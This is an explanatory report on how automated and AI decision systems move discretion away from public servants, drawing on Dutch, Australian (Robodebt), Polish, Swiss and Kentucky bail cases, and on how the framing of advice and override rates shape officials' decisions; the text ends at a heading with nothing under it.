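# How AI systems shift discretion away from public servants, and how the framing of AI advice shapes their decisions

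## Official discretion and the forms AI advice takes

Administrative discretion is a public official's freedom, in law or in practice, to choose between permissible outcomes in a case. A benefits caseworker uses it to decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, and a police officer uses it to let a speeding driver go with a warning. Legislatures write general rules and courts settle a small share of the disputes, but officials apply the rules to particular people, and in a welfare state they do so millions of times a year. Since the 1960s, computers have taken over more and more of this work. At first they stored files and printed letters, and later they calculated entitlements. Systems built with artificial intelligence (AI) now score people for risk, flag files, recommend actions, and summarise or draft documents.

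An official often still signs the decision, but the signature alone does not show whether the official weighed the case or simply accepted what was on the screen. It also does not show how much the form of the output mattered. The same calculation can be presented as a percentage, a coloured marker or an instruction, and officials may respond differently to each. Scholars of law and public administration were studying how computers change who makes decisions well before machine learning reached government offices, and much of the vocabulary of the present debate comes from them.

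### Discretion in law and in practice

*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) starts from the definition of discretion that the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis gave in 1969. A public officer has discretion when the effective limits of the office leave the officer free "to choose among possible courses of action and inaction." Inaction counts as a choice, so a police officer who gives a warning instead of a ticket has used discretion. The effective limits depend on what the official can do in practice, which may be more or less than the statute allows.

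Statutes grant officials some discretion openly. If a law says that an agency may waive a debt in cases of hardship, someone has to decide what counts as hardship. Discretion also comes from vague wording or weak supervision. *Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013) quotes the legal scholar Keith Hawkins, who writes that discretion "may be formally granted, or it may be assumed". It also cites Jeffrey Prottas, who observed that officials feel less pressure to comply when their superiors cannot easily see what they do. An employee of a French welfare office told the researcher Vincent Dubois that before anyone takes a doubtful file to a manager, colleagues informally ask each other what they would do.

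In practice, officials can also have less discretion than the law grants them, because of their workload, supervisors or software. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) points out that checking every tax return in full would take far more people than the tax authorities have. Inspectors must therefore choose which returns to check, a choice the tax code may not mention, and then have little time for the judgement the code does require. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that Dutch municipal social services used to send welfare workers' decisions to a legal reviewer before they took effect. Software can narrow discretion further, since an electronic form with fixed fields has no place for a fact its designers did not foresee.

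The standard account of officials in this position is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. It groups together teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or sanctions. Lipsky argued that the public expects these workers to respond to each individual, but they have so many cases that they must process people in bulk. They cope by inventing routines and shortcuts. Because citizens meet the state through those routines, the routines are in effect the policy, even if the legislature intended something else. Lipsky also thought that no reform would eliminate this discretion. In a passage that Hupe quotes, he wrote that social welfare programmes keep "an irreducible extent to which worker discretion cannot be eradicated".

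### The case for discretion and the case against

Officials need discretion because nobody can write instructions for every case in advance. Somebody has to interpret vague laws, reconcile conflicting instructions, and deal with situations that no rule covers. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, take this argument from Lipsky and the organisation theorist Herbert Simon. The argument is about information, so a sufficiently capable computer system could weaken it. Schmitz and Bryson take a more durable argument from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. Officials in the same office differ in temperament and moral outlook, and they extend and correct one another. Some question an instruction, and a few blow the whistle. If every case goes through the same system, that variety shrinks, however good the system is.

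Discretion also allows an official to give reasons. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* treats this as a commitment of democratic government, under which a person with an unusual case can ask for individual consideration and an explanation from someone accountable. Algorithmic tools rely on statistical patterns, and the article argues that they can mishandle unusual cases and obscure who is responsible for them. It recommends that AI support officials rather than replace them in decisions that touch on fairness, equity or rights.

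But officials did not always use their discretion fairly. Before computers, the officers who awarded Dutch student grants knew many of the students personally and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave young women smaller grants because they assumed women could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis describe a head of department who saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. Students in the same situation received different amounts, and they had few ways to object because, as Zouridis and colleagues note, the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative matters through the 1980s.

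The sociologist Max Weber had made the general case for predictability decades earlier. When officials follow impersonal procedures, outsiders can see how the organisation works, and the elected legislature can trust it to carry out the law. Goldsmith and Yang point out that variation makes compliance harder to check, because audits and performance reviews depend on standard processes. They add that overly tight rules prevent sensible decisions and make officials less willing to carry out a policy at all.

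Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of case. When a decision legally requires only a date of birth and an address, individual judgement adds little except the chance of error or favouritism. But a uniform rule may treat everyone alike and still decide many cases wrongly when the outcome should depend on a parent's state of mind or the reason for a missed deadline.

### From street level to system level

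Bovens and Zouridis used the student grants to show how officials can lose discretion without anybody deciding to abolish it. The ministry brought in its first computers in the mid-1960s to store student records and print the officers' decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it. A template for decision letters needs a fixed set of possible decisions, which in turn needs a standard method of assessment. Once the method is standard, the agency knows which facts it needs and can ask for them on a form. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision.

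The law followed in 1986, when a new Student Finance Act laid down the assessment in great detail. Clerks who typed in forms replaced the officers who had awarded grants. The computer made the decisions, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 the clerks began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the system drew on tax and municipal records. The agency became a system-level bureaucracy, in which the people who design the software make the choices that caseworkers used to make. Its staff build and maintain systems, manage the process, or answer questions and objections from the public.

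Officials lost discretion over traffic fines in the same way, but faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could stop a speeding driver and settle for a reprimand, the public prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider all the circumstances. That year the country moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a central information system. A camera photographs the number plate and a collection agency sends the fine, with no human assessment. The new law did not let drivers get a reduction by showing that a traffic sign had been missing, which had been possible under the old procedure.

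The designers of such systems must decide what a vague term means, which definition to use when two laws differ, and which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the new equivalents of street-level officials, except that a designer's choice applies to every case at once, so it is more like making a rule than applying one. The choice can also be legally wrong, as when the administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense provisions built into the student grant system.

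They limited their claim to large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. Such agencies can automate most easily when the law has an if/then structure, which a programmer can translate into a decision tree, and much less easily when the law lists interests for an official to weigh. Within those limits, the trend continued. According to Zouridis and colleagues, by 2014 computers were making 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit and settling about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year. The system sent the remainder to officials, either because a fraud-risk rule had flagged the case or because the data were incomplete, as with a birth abroad. Zouridis and colleagues also found that data analysts, a newer group, had wide latitude in searching the records for patterns and working out which returns deserve attention. Ministers and senior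 managers must formally approve what the analysts and programmers propose.

Other researchers doubt that discretion moved so completely. Jorna and Wagenaar, who studied Dutch subsidy schemes in 2007, found that officials still interpreted rules and chose between options, but the computer records did not show it. In their view, automation had hidden discretion from managers. Goldsmith and Yang describe a long debate over whether information technology curtails discretion or provides better data that help officials use it well, and they report agreement that the effect depends on the task. They themselves think AI redistributes discretion between front-line staff and managers, and between agencies and citizens.

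Young, Bullock and Lecy, in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, extended the theory to AI. They define discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, so software as well as people can exercise it. They call this artificial discretion and compare it with human discretion at different levels of task specificity and environmental complexity. They expect it to handle more cases at lower cost, and to do some tasks better, but they also see serious problems of equity, manageability and political feasibility. The idea fits systems that learn from data better than the older theory does. In the Dutch grant system, a programmer wrote each rule and could in principle defend it, whereas in a learned system the designers choose the training data and the outcome to predict, and training produces the rule that sorts one applicant from another.

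The term does not specify who should answer for the result, but Schmitz and Bryson insist that people must. They use "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between an official and a machine. In their view, such arrangements result from choices in designing the technology and the institution, so an agency can avoid them.

### Where a choice can be made

A decision about one person usually passes through five points at which somebody could have chosen differently.

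- **The statute.** The legislature decides how much to fix in advance. The Dutch traffic law of 1990 left almost nothing open, while a law that tells officials to weigh several interests leaves a great deal.
- **The software design.** Designers define terms, set thresholds and decide what appears on the screen. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. It looks neutral and may disadvantage women who took maternity leave.
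- **The data entered.** An official who types in the facts can describe them in more than one way, and Zouridis and colleagues report that in complicated areas of law officials steer the outcome like this. When the data come from another agency, that agency's earlier decision does the steering.
- **The case decision.** The official accepts the output, asks for more information, or overrides it, which means deciding differently from what the system recommended.
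- **The review.** A superior, an objections department, an ombudsman or a court looks at the case again.

A new system tends to move choices along this list and seldom removes them. Suppose a law allows officials to waive a repayment in "exceptional circumstances", and the agency's new software offers three boxes: illness, bereavement and natural disaster. The designer has decided most of what "exceptional" means. The caseworker only chooses which box to tick, for example by deciding whether depression counts as an illness. A claimant whose partner emptied the bank account fits none of the boxes and has to hope that the review grants the waiver.

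When a choice is left to the review, the citizen must notice the mistake, understand it and object. The Dutch agencies in the study by Zouridis and colleagues relied on citizens to report errors in their data, although the correction procedure did not always work well. In some systems, a wrong decision could not be deleted once it was stored as a code, so staff could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate. Meanwhile, other agencies went on drawing their data from the same chain.

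### Robodebt

The best-known example of taking a decision away from caseworkers comes from Australia. From 2015 to 2019, its Department of Human Services ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover social security payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Australian law bases these payments on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures were annual. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. Where the average was higher, the person had to prove that the reported figure was right. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

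For example, a person might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefits in the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. The system divides the annual total of A$26,000 by 26, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It counts that A$1,000 as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits, recalculates a lower benefit and treats the difference as a debt. The average is also A$1,000 too low for the working fortnights, but the person claimed nothing then, so that error cannot cancel the other one. A caseworker with the payslips would have seen at once that the earnings stopped before the claim began.

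Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to the official inquiry's overview chapter, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). They contacted the recipient and, if an income discrepancy remained, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. They sometimes averaged income too, often after the recipient had agreed that the average reflected their real income. Robodebt applied averaging automatically to people who did not respond or could not explain the discrepancy, and the department planned to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. To keep staff out of the process, the department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. By late January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

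Robodebt used arithmetic rather than AI. In the typology of Rystrøm and colleagues, it would belong with the hand-coded systems, which follow rules written by people. The calculation was an old one that any clerk could have done by hand. The damage came from a decision to act on the result without an official confirming it, and an agency can make the same decision about a far more sophisticated prediction.

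Later chances to stop the averaging also failed. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was necessary. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system met the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled another department during the drafting of the proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Solicitor-General did not advise until September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. The government then cancelled the debts based on it and repaid the money.

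In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Albanese, quoted the inquiry's main finding that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Several of the inquiry's recommendations concern software design. It asked that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to review, that departments explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

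### What appears on the official's screen

Robodebt mostly bypassed officials, but many AI systems give officials output to work with. The form of that output varies a good deal. The table shows six kinds of output for the same imaginary housing benefit claim.

| Output | What the system produces | What the official still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "30% chance of an overpayment" | Whether 30% is a lot, and what to do about it |
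| Flag | A red marker on the file | Whether the marker has a good cause, and whether to act on it |
| Recommendation | "Suspend payment" | Whether to follow it or override it |
| Summary | One page in place of a forty-page file | The whole case, but perhaps only on the facts in the summary |
| Draft | A letter suspending payment, with reasons | Whether to sign, edit or start again |
| Automatic decision | A letter that goes straight to the claimant | Nothing, unless the claimant objects |

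The same model can produce the prediction, the flag and the recommendation. To turn a prediction into a flag, a designer picks a threshold. This claim gets a red marker if the threshold is 25% but not if it is 35%. The choice depends on how many honest claimants the agency is willing to trouble for each overpayment it finds, which data alone cannot settle. A recommendation adds the judgement that suspending payment is the right response to a risk of this size. An official who sees only "Suspend payment" may not know that anyone made either choice. Kentucky's bail system lets researchers measure how much a recommendation changes decisions when the judge already has the prediction.

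These are differences in framing, meaning the form, wording and selection a system uses to present the same underlying information. For example, "30% chance of an overpayment" and "70% chance that the payments are correct" are the same estimate in two frames. Advice can also be prescriptive, which recommends an action, or descriptive, which reports a feature of the case and leaves the action open. "Suspend payment" is prescriptive, while "The declared rent is twice the local average" is descriptive and also gives the official something to check.

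Summaries and drafts influence officials differently, through what they include and leave out. A summary that contains no advice can still settle a case by omitting the letter that explained a missed deadline. A draft supplies the reasons along with the result, so the official only has to agree with them. An official who had to find the reasons might have discovered that they were weak. Classifying systems only by whether they suggest or replace a decision misses these effects. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that a "suggesting" system could produce a single risk score or paragraphs of text. Goldsmith and Yang are more hopeful about text-generating systems, because an official can question the answer, ask for another and refine it, and may reach a better-informed judgement. This depends on the official having the time and a reason to question the answer.

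Many agencies rely on a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the system's output before it takes effect. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the reviewer does. Adherence is the extent to which officials' decisions follow the system's output, and high adherence is sensible when the advice is good. The risk is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or more readily than the same advice from a person. Researchers have tested Dutch civil servants for this bias in experiments since the country's childcare benefits scandal, but the concern is older. Bovens and Zouridis cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson of expert systems, programs that apply legal rules step by step. Decisions were of much better legal quality when the system supported them fully. Most errors arose when it covered only part of a decision, because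 civil servants relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level office, where an official still works beside the computer, might be the worst of their three arrangements for the rule of law.

Selective adherence is a different problem, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or a prior belief. A caseworker might accept a high fraud score for a claimant from a minority group but look for an innocent explanation when a claimant from the majority has the same score. Outcomes would then be unequal even if the scores were unbiased. An agency that counts only total overrides would probably not notice, because the caseworker does sometimes override the system and the total does not show which claimants benefit.

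## Jobseeker profiling in Poland, Sweden and Switzerland

Public employment services register unemployed people and decide who gets a place on a training course or in a subsidised job. Places are usually scarce, and caseworkers have often had wide discretion in giving them out. Since the 1990s several countries have tried to guide these decisions with a computer assessment of each jobseeker. Caseworkers in Poland almost never changed the assessment, and those in Switzerland mostly did not open theirs.

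*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) distinguishes profiling from targeting. A profiling system predicts how a jobseeker will fare without help, usually as a risk of long-term unemployment, and the agency concentrates its services on people at high risk. A targeting system predicts how the same person would fare after each available programme and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The two can lead to different decisions, because a person at high risk may gain nothing from any of the programmes. Switzerland tested a targeting system. Poland called its system profiling, although the formula did not estimate anyone's chance of finding work.

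When Behncke and colleagues were writing, Sweden's employment service was trying out a profiling system in one county and considering a targeting system. They learned this from a researcher in Uppsala, and their brief note does not cover how Swedish caseworkers responded. This section therefore compares adherence only in Poland and Switzerland.

### Poland's 24 questions

The Polish labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012, when more than two million people were registered as unemployed. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that fewer than 13% had received any kind of employment programme the year before. The law gave priority to certain groups, but these had come to include about 90% of the unemployed, so in practice local office staff chose whom to help. The ministry had no direct authority over those offices, but it could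 propose legislation and supply their software, and in 2014 it used both to introduce profiling.

The software filled in the answers to eight of the 24 questions from existing records, such as the jobseeker's age, sex, education and time out of work. The caseworker asked the other 16 in an interview and picked the answers from fixed lists. The ministry advised caseworkers to keep the lists hidden so that jobseekers could not tailor their replies. One question was what the jobseeker would do to improve their chances of a job. The possible answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, and working without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one.

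Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant the person was less employable. The software added up the points separately for how far the person was from finding work and how ready they were to take a job. It then multiplied the totals by set coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs to propose one of three profiles. The shares in the table come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, written while the system was in use.

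| Profile | Share of jobseekers | Help the person could apply for |
|---|---|---|
| I (most employable) | 2% | Job placement, plus some other services, such as a grant to start a business, if the office thought them justified |
| II | 65% | The widest range, including careers advice, training and subsidised jobs, with penalties for not cooperating |
| III (least employable) | 33% | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that few offices offered |

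About a third of jobseekers had a profile that largely took away their right to apply for a place. Those whose profile allowed them to apply could still miss out if the money ran out.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal documents that show how the ministry set the cut-offs. The law required a profile to suit the individual's needs, but the ministry adjusted the formula on pilot data until it put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. In 2015 it changed the target to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others, and expected this to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Judging by Niklas's figures, the formula met neither target.

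In Poland, ministry officials and staff from eight local offices wrote the questions and set the first scores through discussion, mostly before the government had published a draft of the law. A statistician joined later to refine the questionnaire and fit the formula to the chosen proportions. The theory of system-level bureaucracy would instead predict that programmers and analysts make these choices. Profiling let the ministry ration programmes without asking parliament to approve the ration.

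Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the formula failed basic methodological standards. The data about jobseekers were unreliable, and the ministry had misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical method for measuring traits that nobody can observe directly.

### How often Polish caseworkers changed a profile

Caseworkers had the final say and could replace the proposed profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports ministry figures from 2015 showing that they did so in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, also by Niklas, gives "just under 1 in 100" from early statistics. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur cite later research that puts the figure below 4%. The common statement that caseworkers overrode fewer than 1 in 100 results is therefore right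 for the first years, but below 4% is the safer figure for the system's whole life.

Nearly half the caseworkers (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so not knowing how cannot explain most of the reluctance. To change a profile, a caseworker had to type a justification, and a message highlighted in green warned that the software recorded every change. The ministry could see those changes. Niklas, who co-wrote a 2015 report on the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, says the rate was low because staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

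Caseworkers were severely short of time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each caseworker. One understaffed office was interviewing 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. In 2015, 69% of interviews across the country took four minutes or less, which leaves an average of at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that caseworkers skipped some questions.

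The staff did not think the advice was good, so its quality probably does not explain why they rarely overrode it. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports interviews in which caseworkers criticised the algorithm but were still reluctant to overrule it.

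Some caseworkers got the profile they wanted through the answers they recorded. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, and homelessness was not among them. One caseworker ticked "too much competition" if the person's main problem was having no address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it was personal hygiene. Others asked whether a homeless person also had a health problem, which was on the list. Caseworkers also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. Conditional answers also left room for discretion. Someone might agree to work abroad if the pay were high enough, and the caseworker had to decide whether that counted as a yes.

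Caseworkers who steer the answers don't need to change the result, so the 0.58% doesn't include these cases. Steering did not always help the jobseeker. The ministry's handbook allowed staff to change a profile when a person's attitude seemed not to match their answers, and many staff believed that people in profile III had registered only for the free health insurance. One caseworker told the researchers that the profile was a big plus for her because "I don't have to take care of them." At some offices, staff met people in profile III as rarely as twice a year, and people in profile II up to once a week. A profile III result therefore saved overworked staff time, which gave them less reason to question it.

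### The court ruling and the end of profiling

Jobseekers could not appeal against their profile. Fundacja Panoptykon, the foundation behind the 2015 report, recommended allowing appeals. The report drew on statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. The ministry had refused to publish the scoring rules, arguing that people would manipulate their answers, but in 2016 an administrative court held that the algorithm was public information. According to AlgorithmWatch, some jobseekers then used the published rules to game their results.

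Poland's Supreme Audit Office focused more on the system's effects than on how often staff overrode it. AlgorithmWatch reports that the office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III, which offered the least help.

The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it unanimously in 2018 on procedural grounds. A ministerial regulation listed the personal data that the system used, but the constitution required parliament to set this out in a statute. The Tribunal also noted that the questionnaire, which is not a source of law, had modified the factors in the regulation by making them more specific. The government could have tried to save the system by moving the list of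 data into a statute, but it abolished profiling in 2019. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that moving the list would not have narrowed the gap between the law and the formula.

### The Swiss trial

Swiss caseworkers had complete discretion over programmes, and a jobseeker who refused one could lose benefits. Earlier studies had suggested that caseworkers' choices were no better for jobseekers' employment prospects than random assignment. The Swiss government therefore paid for a trial of Statistically Assisted Programme Selection (SAPS), which ran in 21 employment offices across five regions from early summer to December 2005.

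Behncke and colleagues built the predictions from the records of 460,442 people who had registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. For each current jobseeker, the system estimated how many of the next 12 months the person would spend in stable employment (a job lasting at least three months) if they started each type of programme now. In one example, the estimates were 6.7 months with no programme for the time being, 6.1 after computer training, and 2.7 after a course in job search. The screen marked the statistically best options in green and the worst in red. The researchers advised caseworkers to choose a green option, with a slight preference for the highest number. Caseworkers therefore received both a prediction and a recommendation, and could ignore either without giving a reason.

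Within each office, the researchers randomly assigned 146 caseworkers to a group that could see the predictions and 137 to a control group that could not. They randomised caseworkers rather than jobseekers because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients would probably have applied the same lessons to the others. They had already excluded caseworkers who said they did not want to take part, so if anything the rest should have been more receptive than average. The trial covered 18,713 jobseekers in the first group and 16,677 in the control group.

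The researchers also calculated predictions for the control group's clients, without sharing them, to measure how often caseworkers chose the recommended programme by coincidence. They compared the top recommendation with the first programme each person was given within 90 days, and counted no assignment as a choice of "no programme". The two matched for 12% of jobseekers in both the control group and the group with access. Counting any of the green options as a match raised the figure to 29% in both groups. Allowing more time, and counting second and third programmes, did not reveal a consistent difference either.

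Caseworkers opened the predictions at least once for only 37% of the jobseekers in their group, and 21 of the 142 caseworkers who had clients never opened any. In Geneva, almost no caseworkers opened them and there were signs that the offices had reallocated staff after the randomisation, so Behncke and colleagues left that region out of the main results.

The average could have hidden an influence on the caseworkers who read the predictions. To test this, the researchers attributed any difference between the two groups to the jobseekers whose predictions someone had opened. If reading a prediction had raised the chance of a match by 10 percentage points, for example, the group with access would have scored about 3.7 points higher overall. The estimated effects were close to zero for people already registered when the trial began. For new registrations they were slightly negative, and significant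 only in Basel. The researchers also randomly varied the statistical confidence level behind the green marks, which had no apparent effect on behaviour.

### Why adherence differed

Time pressure had opposite effects in Poland and Switzerland because following the system's advice took extra work only in Switzerland. The Polish questionnaire was compulsory and ended with a profile on the screen, which a busy caseworker could simply accept. Swiss caseworkers were busy too, with up to about 150 clients at once. To use their system, they had to log in to a separate website, look up the client and think about six to eight numbers, so it was easier to ignore it.

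The need to justify an override fits the same pattern. Polish caseworkers had to write a justification that a superior might read, while Swiss caseworkers could depart from the advice without explaining why. Being recorded was probably not enough to cause adherence by itself, since the Swiss system logged every time a caseworker opened a prediction and most predictions stayed unopened. The possibility of having to defend a change seems to have been what mattered in Poland. The Polish evidence is not enough to separate this effect from that of limited time, because every office had the same override rule and many were short of staff.

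Polish caseworkers could not ignore the profile, because it determined which services a jobseeker could get. A caseworker who thought someone in profile III would benefit from an ordinary training course had to change the profile or enter different answers. The Swiss predictions did not restrict access to any programme. Restricting access could in principle have led to more overrides in Poland, but a better profile only allowed the person to apply for a scarce place, so a caseworker could make the effort to override a profile and still have nothing to offer.

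Trust explains staff behaviour least in Poland, where staff followed a tool that many considered useless. It may explain more in Switzerland, where use was optional. Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers were overconfident in their own judgement, or feared that a national version would restrict their freedom. The researchers did not test these explanations separately. Caseworkers may also have had different aims from those the system was meant to serve. Only 25% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-qualified clients was a rapid return to work, which the law puts first, while about 40% said it was improving the client's personal situation. Caseworkers with the second goal could believe the predictions and still consider them irrelevant.

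Experience in North America also suggests that the rules for using a tool matter more than the quality of its statistics. Canada developed a system in the 1990s that left staff full discretion, but abandoned it before use, partly because caseworkers saw it as a threat to their jobs. The United States introduced a system in 1994 that ranks claimants by their risk of using up their benefits. It refers them to services automatically, from the top of the list down, until the places run out, so the caseworker's opinion of the ranking hardly matters. A randomised study in Kentucky found that this system shortened the time on benefits by 2.2 weeks.

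### What an override rate can prove

An override rate measures how often officials' final decisions differ from the system's output. Measuring the system's influence also requires knowing what officials would have decided without that output. Suppose caseworkers change one profile in every 100, an override rate of 1%. If they would have chosen the same profile as the software in 95 of the 100 cases anyway, the software altered four decisions. If they would have agreed in only 60, it altered 39.

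In Basel, Switzerland, caseworkers with access to the predictions chose one of the green options for 44% of their clients. Caseworkers in the control group, who had no access, did so for 45%, so the 44% figure does not show that the system was guiding those decisions.

Poland had no control group, so nobody can say how many profiles would have been different without the software. The low rate of corrections shows that the formal safeguard of letting caseworkers correct the computer hardly ever changed the recorded result. Caseworkers did not necessarily accept the other 99% of results blindly, since some had shaped the answers beforehand and in some cases they must have agreed with the result. Good advice is unlikely to explain so much agreement, given the flaws in the formula and the staff's opinion of it, but there was no independent measure of the right profile to check against.

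A higher override rate would not necessarily have been better, since officials can also overrule good advice. To judge whether overrides help, researchers have to track what happens to people afterwards, as they have done for bail decisions in Kentucky and child welfare screening in Allegheny County. This was not possible in the Swiss trial because both groups of caseworkers made much the same choices, which left no group of jobseekers whose later employment could show whether following the predictions helped. Behncke and colleagues proposed that a future pilot pay caseworkers a bonus for following the predictions.

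## Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Swiss caseworkers saw a prediction and a recommendation on the same screen, so even a strong response would not have shown which of the two they were following. Most agencies introduce both at once, but the US state of Kentucky introduced them separately. Its bail judges could already hear each defendant's risk level, and in June 2011 a new law added a recommendation about how to act on it. The method of calculating the risk stayed the same.

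Bail sets the conditions for releasing a person from jail between arrest and trial. A judge can release the defendant without payment or demand money first, and a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail without being convicted. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, as McKay reports in *Who decides?* (2025). People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and defendants in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

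*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) treats the new law as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control changed the rules for some cases but not others.

### The risk level and the new law

Kentucky's pretrial agency had built its own checklist from the state's court records to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. An officer interviewed each person after arrest, answered 12 yes-or-no questions and added up the points. A pending case counted for seven points, a previous misdemeanour conviction for two, and a missed court date for a traffic offence for one. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

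Within 24 hours the officer telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could also mention the risk level, but not the score behind it. The judge then decided in a few minutes, without the defendant on the line.

The law, House Bill 463, took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the number of people incarcerated in Kentucky. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional.

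About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. The legislature recommended such release for risk scores below 14. A recommendation that matched judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, so legislators were asking judges to release far more people without money bail.

### Comparing the risk groups before and after

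Albright used about 131,000 initial bail decisions from between March 2011 and June 2013, a period in which the checklist did not change. Under one of the law's roughly 110 sections, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. This would have changed the mix of people in jail, so Albright excluded the offences it covered.

Albright used a differences-in-differences design to estimate the law's effect on the cases it covered. She measured how much the rate of lenient bail (release without money bail) changed after June 2011 for low and moderate risk defendants, then subtracted the change for high risk defendants, whom the law did not affect because they received no recommendation. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because judges might have become more lenient that summer anyway.

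The law is estimated to have raised the rate of lenient decisions in low and moderate risk cases by about 15 percentage points, from 31% to 46%, a relative increase of about 50%. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13. It rose by 14.8 points from 60% at a score of 0, and by 10.1 points from 18% at a score of 13, which is a larger increase in proportion to the starting rate.

The design assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. They did so before June 2011, but the data cover less than three months of that period, which is a short time for spotting a diverging trend. The result hardly changed when Albright controlled for the judge, the county, the charge, and the defendant's race and gender.

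Judges still required money bail in about half the cases where the law advised against it. Although this override rate is very high, comparison with earlier decisions shows that the advice strongly influenced judges.

### Scores of 13 and 14

High risk defendants differ from low risk ones in many ways, so judges' treatment of the two groups could have diverged for reasons that the monthly figures don't show. Albright therefore also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Only defendants who scored 13 or lower received the lenient recommendation, and a single missed traffic hearing could raise a person's score above 13.

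After the law, defendants who scored just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation accounts for only part of this gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and previous felony convictions were less common just below the line (around 40% of cases, against 60% just above it). Both of these differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. This method, called a differences-in-discontinuities design, measures the gap at a cut-off in two periods and attributes the increase to whatever was new.

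Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so a rise of 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40%. This increase applies to defendants with scores near the cutoff, while the 50% figure is an average over everyone at low or moderate risk.

### How the 80% figure bounds the effect

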